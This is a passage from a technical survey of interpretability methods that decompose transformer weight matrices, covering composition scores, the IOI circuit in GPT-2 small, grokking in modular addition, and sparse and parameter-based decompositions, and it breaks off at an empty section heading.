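where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the energy. The score needs a baseline, because two unrelated matrices do not score zero. If the two have random orientations relative to each other in the $d$-dimensional stream, the expected value of $S^2$ is exactly $1/d$, whatever their singular values. In GPT-2 small a typical score is therefore about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036.

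The score for a whole matrix hides individual terms. Because the trigger directions are orthogonal,

$$S(R, W_{\text{out}})^2 = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\|W_{\text{out}}\|^2}\; S(R, u_i)^2, \qquad S(R, u_i) = \frac{\|R\,u_i\|}{\|R\|}.$$

The squared score of the whole matrix is the average of its terms' squared scores, weighted by energy. Suppose a reader responds only to the toy layer's weaker write direction, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. That term has the highest score, 1, but only 20 percent of the energy, so the whole matrix scores $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$, below the random baseline of 0.71 for two dimensions. In a real layer, a term with 0.5 percent of the energy could have a squared score 20 times the baseline and still raise the matrix's squared score by less than 10 percent.

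A term's maximum score depends on the reader $R$, because the largest possible $S(R,u)^2$ is one divided by the stable rank of $R$. An attention head with 64 equal singular values could reach a score of 0.125, more than three times the baseline. A random $W_{\text{in}}$ with $4d$ rows has a stable rank of about $0.44d$, so no write direction can score more than 1.5 times the baseline. A composition score with a whole later MLP layer is therefore nearly uninformative unless that layer's input weights are concentrated in a few directions.

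It makes more sense to compute the cosine between $u$ and each later neuron's input weights. In 768 dimensions, the largest cosine among 3,072 random neurons would be about 0.13 in absolute value by chance alone.

The fixed parts of normalisation fold into the neighbouring matrices as before, so for an RMSNorm model the product to study is $R\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,W_{\text{out}}$. The model still divides by the stream's size, so if the stream has doubled in size by the time a reader uses it, the same write has half the influence. Virtual weights in such models therefore give the relative strengths of connections into one reader at one token, but not absolute strengths that can be compared across layers or texts.

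Like direct contributions to the logits, virtual weights leave out whatever the layers in between do with $u$.

### Links between attention heads

The clearest demonstration that singular terms can reveal a circuit's connections concerns attention heads. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) started from the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. In that circuit, duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name and send a signal to inhibition heads. The inhibition heads act on the mover heads' queries, which reduces the mover heads' attention to the repeated name, and the mover heads copy the other name.

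When Merullo and colleagues computed composition scores for whole matrices, pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score above random pairs. They then took the SVD of each earlier head's output-value matrix and scored its 64 rank-one terms separately. When they scored the terms of head 6 in layer 8, an inhibition head, against the query-key matrix of mover head 9 in layer 9, one term was five standard deviations above the average of the 64. The other inhibition heads had similar outliers. A duplicate-token head in layer 3 had two outlier terms when scored against an inhibition head.

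The method found no such outlier in the one example of key composition, where a previous-token head feeds an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. A communication link therefore does not always align with one or two singular terms. The signal may occupy more directions, or the SVD may split its directions across several terms.

To test the links, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the highest-scoring term of an inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7 to 14 percent, although deleting the one in head 3 of layer 7 had little effect. A more informative test kept only one term in each inhibition head, and it showed that the write direction with the largest singular value was not the one that carried the signal.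 Keeping only the highest-scoring term reduced the average difference from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the term with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04.

They also replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of one write direction. Shifting the multiple one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and shifting it the other way made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. The direction therefore appears to encode a name's position rather than its identity. When they patched the inhibition terms between matched prompts, the logit difference fell by 97.5 percent but only 35 percent of the answers changed, so the patch typically removed the model's preference without reversing it.

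#### A three-dimensional index

The same heads also mattered in longer lists. In the paper's "laundry list" task, a text lists 3 to 20 objects, repeats all but one in a new order, and stops where the missing object should follow. GPT-2 small gets worse as the list grows and tends to predict the last object.

Scaling one write direction could make the mover head attend to the first or last object, but not to those between. Merullo and colleagues therefore scaled three of the strongest inhibition terms together, trying every combination of multipliers from −100 to 100 in steps of 10. The resulting three-dimensional space divided into regions, one for each list position, and the settings in each region made the mover head attend to the object at that position. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

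Setting the three terms to a point in the right region raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 percent, roughly the unmodified model's level with four. The intervention uses the position of the correct answer, so these results don't represent an improvement in the model's own ability. They do show that the mover head can read an index that the inhibition heads often fail to write accurately. Crowding in the space is a plausible explanation for the model's errors on long lists, but the accuracy gain alone does not establish that crowding causes them.

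#### Using the scores to find new links

The scores recovered much of the IOI circuit from the weights alone. In Pythia-160M, one inhibition head passed information to a mover head mainly through a single term. The search also found an unfamiliar link in GPT-2 small. The leading term of head 3 in layer 8 had the strongest composition with the same mover head, but deleting that term changed the attention difference on IOI by less than 0.01.

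That head attends more to nouns that suit the current verb, for example to "pork" after "eating" but not after "drinking". Merullo and colleagues suggest that it marks relevant words for copying. When they added a large multiple of its write direction to the residual stream, the mover head's attention to those words rose slightly on average, but the effect was inconsistent across examples. They found the connection from its high composition score, but still needed data and interventions to work out its function.

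#### What carries over to MLP layers

The downstream half of the method in *Talking Heads* transfers directly to MLP layers, although the paper does not analyse them. A singular term of $W_{\text{out}}$ writes along one direction, just as a term of an output-value matrix does, so an analyst can score $u_i$ against the same query, key and value matrices.

Once the attention pattern is known, a head's output is linear in the residual stream, so both singular vectors of its output-value matrix are stream directions. The analyst can therefore look for earlier heads that write along the input singular vector. This upstream search does not work for MLP layers, because an MLP layer's trigger direction has no corresponding direction in the stream.

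The search is also larger, since $W_{\text{out}}$ has 768 terms and a head in GPT-2 small has 64. Pairing each write direction in the first MLP layer with each of the three input types of the 132 heads in later layers gives about 304,000 pairs. If unrelated scores followed a normal distribution, about 410 pairs would score more than three standard deviations above average by chance. A threshold of five standard deviations would be safer, with 0.09 false positives expected. A distribution with heavier tails would produce more, so rotating the write directions at random and recomputing the scores is a better control than assuming normality.

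Rotary position embeddings complicate the analysis for both heads and MLPs. They rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so models that use them have no fixed query-key matrix. Merullo and colleagues suggested scoring the query and key matrices separately but did not try it.

### Large virtual weights that do not help

A large virtual weight shows that two parts are strongly connected, but the connection may not be useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured how often a connection's strength fails to match its usefulness. The Anthropic model it studied has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It has no normalisation layers, so multiplying its matrices gives the exact virtual weights.

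Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Interference arises because the residual stream is narrow. The direct path from input tokens to output logits is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, or about 16.8 million virtual weights, but its rank is at most 256. Training therefore cannot set all of these weights independently, and adjusting some to predict common sequences changes others.

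The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to the MLP layer and expanded the model into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. They scored the weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove a weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the predicted distribution, whether for better or worse:

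$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(\delta)\big],$$

where $\delta_t$ is the weight's contribution to token $t$'s logit and the variance uses the model's probabilities $p$. This is the average over text of the quantity $F$ that Xu used to study the unembedding's weakest directions.

A large weight has little effect if its target token is implausible in context. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was roughly three orders of magnitude less effective than the most effective weights from the same token.

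Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all magnitudes. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and those weights were helpful. Removing the 70 percent of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had positive average helpfulness, so pruning the interference weights still leaves a very dense model.

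The upstream weights of a feature can also be misleading. One transcoder feature responds almost only to newlines in blocks of code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, while the newline token's weight is small and other whitespace tokens have strongly negative weights. On real text, attention supplies a second position signal that almost cancels the first (a regression slope of −0.993) and leaves a roughly constant bias, so the feature does not detect position, as its largest weights would suggest. It activates when attention brings in evidence of code, and the negative weights, which a list of the strongest positive inputs would omit, stop it from activating on whitespace other than newlines.

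These results concern tokens and transcoder features rather than singular directions, but the unembedding scores $W_U u$ are also virtual weights and have the same problem. The top token in a direction's list may be one that the model always gives a very low probability when $v \cdot h$ is large. To screen for this, the analyst can multiply each virtual weight by the actual values of $v \cdot h$ and weight the logit changes by the model's probabilities on the same texts. For a link to an attention head, the analyst can instead check whether the head's attention pattern or output changes on texts where the term is active.

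### Modular addition as a worked case

A write direction can be traced more completely in small transformers trained on modular addition, because researchers have largely worked out the algorithm these models learn. The model receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and predicts $(a+b) \bmod P$, the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $P$. Such models first memorise their training examples and much later begin to answer unseen ones correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

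*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) reverse-engineers a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo $P = 113$. For each of several frequencies $\omega_k = 2\pi k/P$, the transformer represents each number as an angle on a circle and then adds the angles.

1. The embedding maps $a$ to $\cos(\omega_k a)$ and $\sin(\omega_k a)$, and does the same for $b$.
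2. The attention and MLP layers combine these with trigonometric identities such as $\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$.
3. The output matrix and unembedding give each candidate answer $c$ a logit proportional to $\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$, summed over the frequencies.

Each cosine is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $P$, as the paper's companion website explains. A single frequency separates the answers poorly because, with $P = 113$, the correct answer scores 1 and the next-highest answers score $\cos(2\pi/113)$, about 0.998. The next-highest answers differ between frequencies, so summing the cosines over several frequencies widens the margin.

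#### The write directions and their triggers

The last step determines the rank of the map from neurons to logits. Expanding the cosine gives

$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\omega_k(a+b))\,\cos(\omega_k c) + \sin(\omega_k(a+b))\,\sin(\omega_k c),$$

so for each frequency the layer needs only two output patterns over the candidates $c$, one cosine and one sine. With $K$ frequencies,

$$W_U W_{\text{out}} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[\cos(\omega_k c)\; p_k^{\top} + \sin(\omega_k c)\; q_k^{\top}\Big],$$

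where $\cos(\omega_k c)$ stands for the vector of that function's values over all $c$, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are directions in the hidden activations. The right-hand side has rank at most $2K$, so five frequencies would give rank 10.

Nanda and colleagues found that sinusoids of a few key frequencies approximate the product $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ well. They traced the upstream half of the circuit by projecting the hidden activations $h$ onto the matching directions $p_k$ and $q_k$. This revealed the trigonometric identities, with $p_k \cdot h$ tracking $\cos(\omega_k(a+b))$ and $q_k \cdot h$ tracking $\sin(\omega_k(a+b))$. Removing the key frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95 percent improved performance slightly, presumably because those frequencies held remnants of memorised answers.

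The analysis used Fourier directions rather than singular ones, and the two can differ. A cosine and a sine of the same frequency are orthogonal over the $P$ candidates and have the same norm. If the layer uses them equally, their singular values are equal, and the SVD can return any rotation of the pair. If two frequencies have equal strength, the SVD can also mix them, and each write direction then looks like an irregular wave. The SVD recovers the subspace in each case, but the analyst needs to know the Fourier basis to interpret it.

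That choice matters a great deal for multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines transformers trained on $ab \bmod p$. Earlier researchers had found that the model seemed to use all frequencies, but this was because they used the Fourier transform suited to addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one generator, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 5, for example, $3 = 2^3$ and $4 = 2^2$, so their product is $2^5 = 32$, which leaves remainder 2. When the paper reorders the numbers by exponent, the embedding's spectrum becomes sparse and the neurons fall into clusters by frequency. Reordering a matrix's rows does not change its rank, so the rank would have been the same in both analyses. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, likewise point out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition, and study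 how networks learn other group operations.

#### How many directions the trained matrices use

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) measured the rank of each matrix in a similar transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream, 512 neurons, no normalisation and $P = 97$. They trained it from 30 random initialisations, and 29 of the runs grokked. Six more runs with weaker weight decay (which shrinks weights during training) memorised the data without generalising.

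| Matrix | Maximum rank | Directions for 99% of accuracy | Directions for 99% of energy | Same, runs that only memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_{\text{in}}$ | 128 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 68–84 |
| $W_{\text{out}}$ | 128 | 8.7 | 11.8 | 61–79 |
| $W_U$ | 98 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 62–73 |
| Hidden activations | 512 | 17.2 | 23.6 | not reported |

The figures are averages over 14 grokked runs, except in the last column, which gives the range over the seven that did not grok. About four frequencies held 90 percent of the embedding's Fourier power, which predicts eight directions, close to the number $W_{\text{out}}$ needed. Keeping only the top directions of $W_{\text{out}}$ preserved 99.95 percent of the test accuracy, while keeping a random subspace of the same size left it at 8 percent.

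Accuracy is a lenient criterion, because a truncated matrix can distort the logits considerably without changing the top answer. Mehendale and Chopra therefore also counted the directions needed to keep the logits within 10 percent of their original values. For $W_{\text{out}}$ the count was about 9 once the model had fully generalised, so the two criteria give similar counts in this transformer.

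The two counts differ sharply in a second network that the paper studies, a stand-alone MLP with no attention or residual stream. After this network generalised, the number of first-layer directions needed for accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 of 128, while the number needed to preserve the outputs stayed at 122. Removing directions changed the predictions less easily than before, but the network still used almost all its directions. It spreads its first-layer weights over most of the 48 available frequencies, whereas in one run of the transformer, five frequencies carried 87.9 percent of the logits' power. The two networks were trained separately with different losses, so this difference is not evidence that the transformer's own MLP layer uses dozens of frequencies to produce a simple output.

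The low rank comes from training here rather than from the architecture, since runs that only memorised kept far more directions. It does not seem to cause generalisation, because the effective rank of $W_{\text{in}}$ fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy first reached 95 percent. Forcing $W_{\text{in}}$ to have low rank from the start also never made the model generalise sooner, and similar limits on the embedding prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs. Mehendale and Chopra did not impose such a limit on $W_{\text{out}}$.

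#### Where the MLP layer reads and writes

Mehendale and Chopra also compared the subspaces that neighbouring parts use. For two 11-dimensional subspaces of the stream, they found the pairs of directions that match most closely and averaged the cosines of the angles between the directions in each pair. The average for random subspaces was 0.248.

The subspace that $W_{\text{out}}$ writes to and the one that the unembedding reads had an average cosine of 0.885. The match between what attention writes and what $W_{\text{in}}$ reads was 0.923, and it was just as close in runs that never grokked (0.839 to 0.947). Mehendale and Chopra conclude that sharing subspaces is not specific to grokking. They report no figure from the other runs for $W_{\text{out}}$ and the unembedding, so applying the conclusion to that link is an extrapolation. It is reasonable because the MLP's write in a one-layer model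 can lower the loss only through the unembedding, and training should align the two whether or not the model generalises. A close match between the subspace one component writes to and the one another reads is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm they implement.

The subspaces that the MLP layer reads from and writes to had an average cosine of 0.330, little above chance, so knowing where the layer writes gives almost no information about where its input comes from.

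#### Why the write directions do not identify the algorithm

In this transformer the hidden activations need about twice as many directions as $W_{\text{out}}$, so the computation behind the output map is not especially high-dimensional. A constructed example shows that it could be. Give an MLP layer one neuron for each of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ pairs of inputs, and let the neuron for the pair $(i,j)$ output 1 when $a = i$ and $b = j$, and 0 otherwise. A ReLU can do this by adding the two indicators and subtracting 1. Now let each neuron write

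$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(\omega_k(i+j-c))$$

to the logit of every candidate $c$.

This layer is a lookup table that performs no trigonometry on its inputs, and its hidden activations span 12,769 dimensions. Yet its map from neurons to logits has exactly the form given above, with the same sines and cosines and a rank of at most $2K$. Its write directions, their effect on the logits and the results of removing a frequency would all match those of the model that adds angles.

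The neuron activations upstream of the write direction rule out a lookup table. Nanda and colleagues found that a quadratic polynomial in sines and cosines of a single frequency approximates each neuron's activation well. A neuron in a lookup table would respond to only one pair of inputs, so its activity would be spread evenly over all frequencies.

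## Decompositions that drop the requirement of orthogonal directions

The modular-addition transformer needs about nine write directions in a 128-dimensional stream, and the sines and cosines behind them are orthogonal, so an SVD suits it well. A language model may have to represent far more features (properties of the text, such as being about dogs) than its stream has dimensions. It can do so through superposition, which means giving features overlapping directions. This causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that an SVD cannot separate such features, because it returns no more terms than the rank of the matrix, which for $W_{\text{out}}$ is at most $d$.

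### What an SVD does to overlapping features

Two features are enough to show the problem. Suppose one neuron fires on text about dogs and another on text about cats, and they write unit vectors 60 degrees apart:

$$W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 \\ 0 & \sqrt{3}/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A single neuron triggers each feature, so the triggers are orthogonal, but the write vectors are not. The SVD returns the bisector of the two write vectors, with singular value 1.22, and the direction perpendicular to it, with singular value 0.71. Neither direction is a feature. On a text about dogs, $h = (1,0)$, the first term writes 0.87 along the bisector and the second writes 0.5 along the perpendicular. Both terms are active on every text about either animal, so deleting the first to remove dogs would damage cats equally.

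The SVD's two write directions can still be useful. They span the same plane as the two features, so an analyst who interprets the plane loses no information. The bisector is also the normalised average of the features, and a later layer might use that average as a signal for "pets".

The same happens with more features. If $n$ features have orthogonal triggers and write unit vectors with a cosine of $c > 0$ between every pair, then

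$$\sigma_1^2 = 1 + (n-1)\,c, \qquad \sigma_2^2 = \dots = \sigma_n^2 = 1 - c.$$

With ten features and $c = 0.5$, the first write direction is the features' average and accounts for 55 percent of the energy. The other nine singular values are equal, so the SVD can return any rotation of the remaining directions and does not recover the individual features.

The SVD recovers even less when the features are unrelated. Five unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle give two equal singular values, so any perpendicular pair of unit vectors in the plane is a valid choice of singular vectors. A large matrix made entirely of learned features can also look like noise. If each of $m$ orthogonal triggers writes a unit vector in an independent random direction, the matrix has almost the same spectrum as a random matrix.

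Without orthogonality, the decomposition is no longer unique. If $W_{\text{out}} = UV^{\top}$, where the columns of $U$ are write directions and those of $V$ are triggers, then $(UM)(M^{-1}V^{\top})$ is an equally exact decomposition for any invertible matrix $M$. The neurons themselves are one such decomposition, with $m$ overlapping write directions. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) treats a weight matrix as the product of two larger matrices, with one intermediate dimension per feature that is not visible in the product. Any method that tries to recover the two matrices needs another criterion for choosing among the possible factorizations.

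### Tiled SVD

Manvi and Tajreen divide the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ into blocks and take a separate SVD of each. For Gemma-2-2B, they split the 9,216 columns, one per neuron, into 18 blocks of 512 by default. Write directions are orthogonal within a block but not between blocks, so there can be 9,216 of them in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream. The terms from all the blocks still sum exactly to $W_{\text{out}}$.

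With one neuron per block, this method recovers both features in the pet example, but only because each feature has its own neuron. If the triggers were $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, the two columns would be the bisector and its perpendicular, and the method would return the same directions as the ordinary SVD. The blocks also depend on the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary because shuffling the neurons along with their input weights leaves the model unchanged.

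Manvi and Tajreen tested seven weight matrices in each of 26 layers and report that all 182 passed their checks, but the thresholds are low. One check requires the block directions to hold at least 0.005 more of each write's squared length than random directions do. The whole-matrix SVD, which scored 0.012 to 0.016 in the reported layers, would also pass. Another check requires a rank correlation of only 0.05 between a direction's token list and its measured effect on the logits, and Manvi and Tajreen waive it in the first six layers. A third compares the blocks with the whole-matrix SVD, but overlapping directions inflate the average it uses. The software also tries several block widths and keeps the best trial that passes.

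The suite can reject a matrix, since the raw up-projection and attention value matrices failed. They passed only after Manvi and Tajreen replaced them with estimates of the maps the model effectively applies to real text. But every final entry passed, so the result doesn't show where the method works well and where it barely works. Running the suite on an untrained model would show how much of the pass rate comes from the thresholds.

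They also reconstructed each write from at most eight directions, chosen separately for each token, and compared the result with a random set of directions. This comparison is more informative than the pass rate. With one direction per block, the reconstruction captured 54 percentage points more of the write's energy than the random set did in layer 6, and 23 points more in layer 0. With 16 directions per block, the advantage fell slightly in layer 6 and rose to 30 points in layer 0.

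### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace orthogonality with sparsity in the weights. They look for rank-one terms that each involve only some of the neurons and some of the stream's coordinates. In column notation, the method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\,W_{\text{out}}\,h - \sum_i (v_i \cdot h)\,u_i\Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \big(\|v_i\|_0 + \|u_i\|_0\big) \le K,$$

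where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts nonzero entries. The error is the same as in activation-weighted SVD, but the constraint limits the number of nonzero entries rather than the rank. No formula gives the optimum. The solver alternates between the triggers and the write vectors, solving a least-squares problem for one set at a time and keeping only as many entries as the budget allows.

In their main test, Yan and colleagues replaced the output matrix of layer 8 in GPT-2 small. The replacement had half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix and came close to the original model's loss after calibration on a few thousand tokens, while the trained alternatives needed about a million.

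One of those alternatives was a transcoder. In its usual form, a transcoder replaces a whole MLP layer with a wider learned layer,

$$z = \text{ReLU}(E\,x + b), \qquad y \approx D\,z + b',$$

trained to reproduce the original output while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. The columns of $D$ are its write directions, and there can be many more than $d$ of them. Each feature reads the stream along one row of $E$, which avoids the problem of tracing a trigger direction back through the MLP's nonlinearity. For the layer-8 comparison, Yan and colleagues trained a version that replaces only the output matrix.

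They then extracted circuits for indirect object identification, greater-than, gendered pronouns and Python docstring completion. They ranked the terms by a gradient estimate of their effect and tested the top ones for sufficiency and necessity, using average activations as replacements. At matched loss, the sparse terms needed fewer "active edges" (nonzero weights in the selected terms) than the transcoder to reach the same sufficiency and necessity. The pattern held for single matrices in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B.

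An exact SVD and a random orthogonal basis also needed more edges than the sparse terms. Yan and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from sparsity rather than from factorisation alone. But counting edges favours sparse terms. An SVD term of this matrix has about 3,840 nonzero entries, one for each neuron and each stream coordinate. In a related analysis of all 12 output matrices, the method produced 9,208 terms, or about 767 per matrix. If the layer-8 factorisation also had about 767 terms, each would average about 1,540 nonzero entries. A sparse circuit could then use twice as many terms as an SVD circuit and still have fewer edges.

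Although the method allows overlapping directions, those 767 terms are no more than an SVD can produce in the 768-dimensional stream. The sparsity of the write vectors also depends on the coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so rotating the stream would change which factorisations are sparse.

At 75 percent sparsity, a version of the factorisation fitted to the weights alone had a relative error of 0.366, which corresponds to 13 percent of the matrix's energy. The version fitted to activations had a larger error in the weights, 0.415, but degraded the model's predictions less.

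Errors accumulate when the method replaces many matrices. After Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44, but the resulting weights are no longer a decomposition of the original ones.

The evidence on what the terms mean is weaker. Yan and colleagues examined six terms from a greater-than circuit drawn from all the output matrices, taking the two highest-ranked terms in each of three layers. Four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements, but the labels were based on the strongest activations in a sample of only 2,048 tokens.

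### Groups of neurons that fire together

Another approach decomposes the hidden activations and uses $W_{\text{out}}$ only to translate the result. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, collect $n$ activation vectors as the columns of a matrix $H$ and approximate it by

$$H \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0.$$

Each of the $k$ columns of $Z$ is a weighted group of neurons, and $Y$ records how strongly each token uses each group. This is semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, so the entries of $Y$ must be nonnegative, but those of $Z$ can have either sign. The algorithm keeps only the largest entries in each column of $Z$. Multiplying a group $z_i$ by the output matrix gives its write direction, $f_i = W_{\text{out}}\,z_i$, so the layer's write is approximately a nonnegative combination of the $f_i$.

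In the pet example, the method can return each neuron as its own group, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps these groups to the two features. Nonnegative usage alone does not guarantee this result, because the groups $(1,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,1)$ can also reproduce every nonnegative activation vector exactly. The sparsity step has to rule them out.

Shafran and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model described each group from the texts that used it most, then wrote new sentences with and without the described concept. More than 75 percent of the groups matched the sentences with the concept better than those without it. This result was comparable to that of large public sparse autoencoders and better than that of autoencoders with the same number of features trained on the same data.

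They also added each direction to the model while it generated text, and a language model rated how well the text expressed the concept. The neuron groups scored higher than the autoencoders in every tested layer of Gemma and Llama, and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples. In later layers, however, each concept description came from the tokens that its direction promotes. Success in those layers partly shows that the token list predicts the direction's effect, which is a weaker result than finding a concept the model uses on its own.

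In GPT-2 large, Shafran and colleagues found some neurons shared by the groups for all seven days of the week and others exclusive to one day. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the logits of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's exclusive neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the others in 40 of 42 cases. An SVD's leading direction would be most useful in a case like this, where the features have a large common part, but the SVD would probably mix together the differences between the days.

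Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 groups per layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that systematic comparisons with autoencoders at large scale remain limited. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) later used the groups to remove concept-related directions from the MLP weights of Gemma-2-2B-it. The edited model still answered 43.7 percent of multiple-choice questions about the concept correctly, compared with 25 percent by chance. An erasure method based on sparse autoencoders lowered accuracy to 32.9 percent, with about the same damage to knowledge of similar topics.

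### Training components so that each input needs few of them

Parameter decomposition looks for parts of the weights such that the model needs only a few on any one input, a criterion closer to the idea of superposition. In the pet example, the model needs both SVD terms for a text about dogs but only one of the two feature terms, so the features meet this criterion better. This depends on the data. If dogs and cats always appeared together and equally strongly, the bisector alone would be enough.

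Braun and colleagues' version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, trains a set of components with three losses. The components must sum to the original weights, the few with the largest estimated effect on an input must reproduce the model's output, and each component should have low rank. Their simplest test was a small network that stores five features in two dimensions. The method found five components whose directions matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.998, though they were about 11 percent too short. Braun and colleagues describe training in this setting as very brittle. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report a method that needs less compute, is less sensitive to its settings and avoids the shrinkage, but they too demonstrated it on small models.

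#### A whole language model

The first application to a full language model is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Its MLP matrices have the same shape as those in GPT-2 small. VPD writes each matrix as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta,$$

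where $C$ can exceed the rank of $W$ and the remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. A second network predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each component at each token. Training then multiplies each component by a mask $m_c$ anywhere between $g_c$ and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. Some masks are random, and others come from an optimiser that tries to change the output as much as possible. Further penalties keep $g_c$ small and discourage components that the model needs often.

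The range of masks in VPD keeps the method from dividing one mechanism into many narrow components and using a different one on each text. Components marked unimportant can return at any strength, so the unused narrow components would spoil the output. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of available components from half to four times the original. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used more features whenever more were available.

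In the main decomposition, 9,972 components remained in use across 24 matrices, and each token required 205 on average. The average matrix therefore had about 415 components, fewer than the 768 terms of an SVD. The method can represent more features than dimensions, and individual matrices may still have more than 768 components.

How closely the decomposed model matches the original depends heavily on the masks. The original model's loss was 2.71. The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with all components at full strength and 2.94 with only the important ones. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training compute. The decomposition fails against stronger adversaries. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily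 be desirable, but a divergence of 25.3 means that the supposedly unimportant components can still destroy the output.

VPD had a better trade-off between sparsity and loss than transcoders when each method used its standard training objective. This advantage disappeared when both methods used the same objective, though VPD's performance depended less on using the same objective for training and testing. Some VPD components took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether $v_c \cdot h$ was positive or negative, much like the two ends of a singular direction.

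#### Larger models

The results in larger pretrained models are less encouraging for VPD. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared it with their own method, ASPD, on the layer-13 output matrix of Gemma-2-2B. ASPD approximates the matrix's output by

$$W_{\text{out}}\,h \approx \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot h)\,u_c,$$

where each gate $g_c$ is 0 or 1. The gates come from a sparse encoder of the residual stream, which must also reconstruct the stream, so every weight component is paired with an activation feature. Training matches the output of the one matrix directly instead of sending a signal back from the model's final predictions. All methods in the comparison had 36,864 components, used 32 per token on average, and trained on two billion tokens.

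| Method | Intruder score | Overlap between components | Selectivity of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.62 | 0.03 | 2.7 |
| Transcoder variant | 0.29 | 0.10 | 4.3 |
| VPD | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.7 |

The intruder score is the share of cases in which a language model spots the one text out of five that does not belong to a component; chance is 0.20. Selectivity compares how much removing chosen components affects a target feature with how much it affects other features, relative to removing random components. For VPD's components, the model spotted the odd text no more often than chance, and removing them was less selective than removing random ones. The model did much better on ASPD's components, but the transcoder variant gave more selective edits.

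Yan and colleagues had similar trouble on the layer-8 matrix of GPT-2 small, where the original form of VPD never came close enough to the model's loss to be included in the circuit comparison. Both teams were promoting rival methods and applied VPD to one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model. The failures may partly reflect how the two teams trained VPD. Still, neither team got good results from VPD when decomposing a single output matrix in a pretrained model, so its success on the four-layer model may not extend to larger ones.

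One weakness of ASPD as a decomposition of weights is that its components have to reproduce the output of $W_{\text{out}}$ on real text but need not add up to $W_{\text{out}}$ itself. Cao and colleagues left out the loss that would enforce the sum because it gave mixed or negative results in their tests. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, which makes the boundary between decomposing a matrix and training a replacement for it less clear.

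### The exact route for bilinear layers

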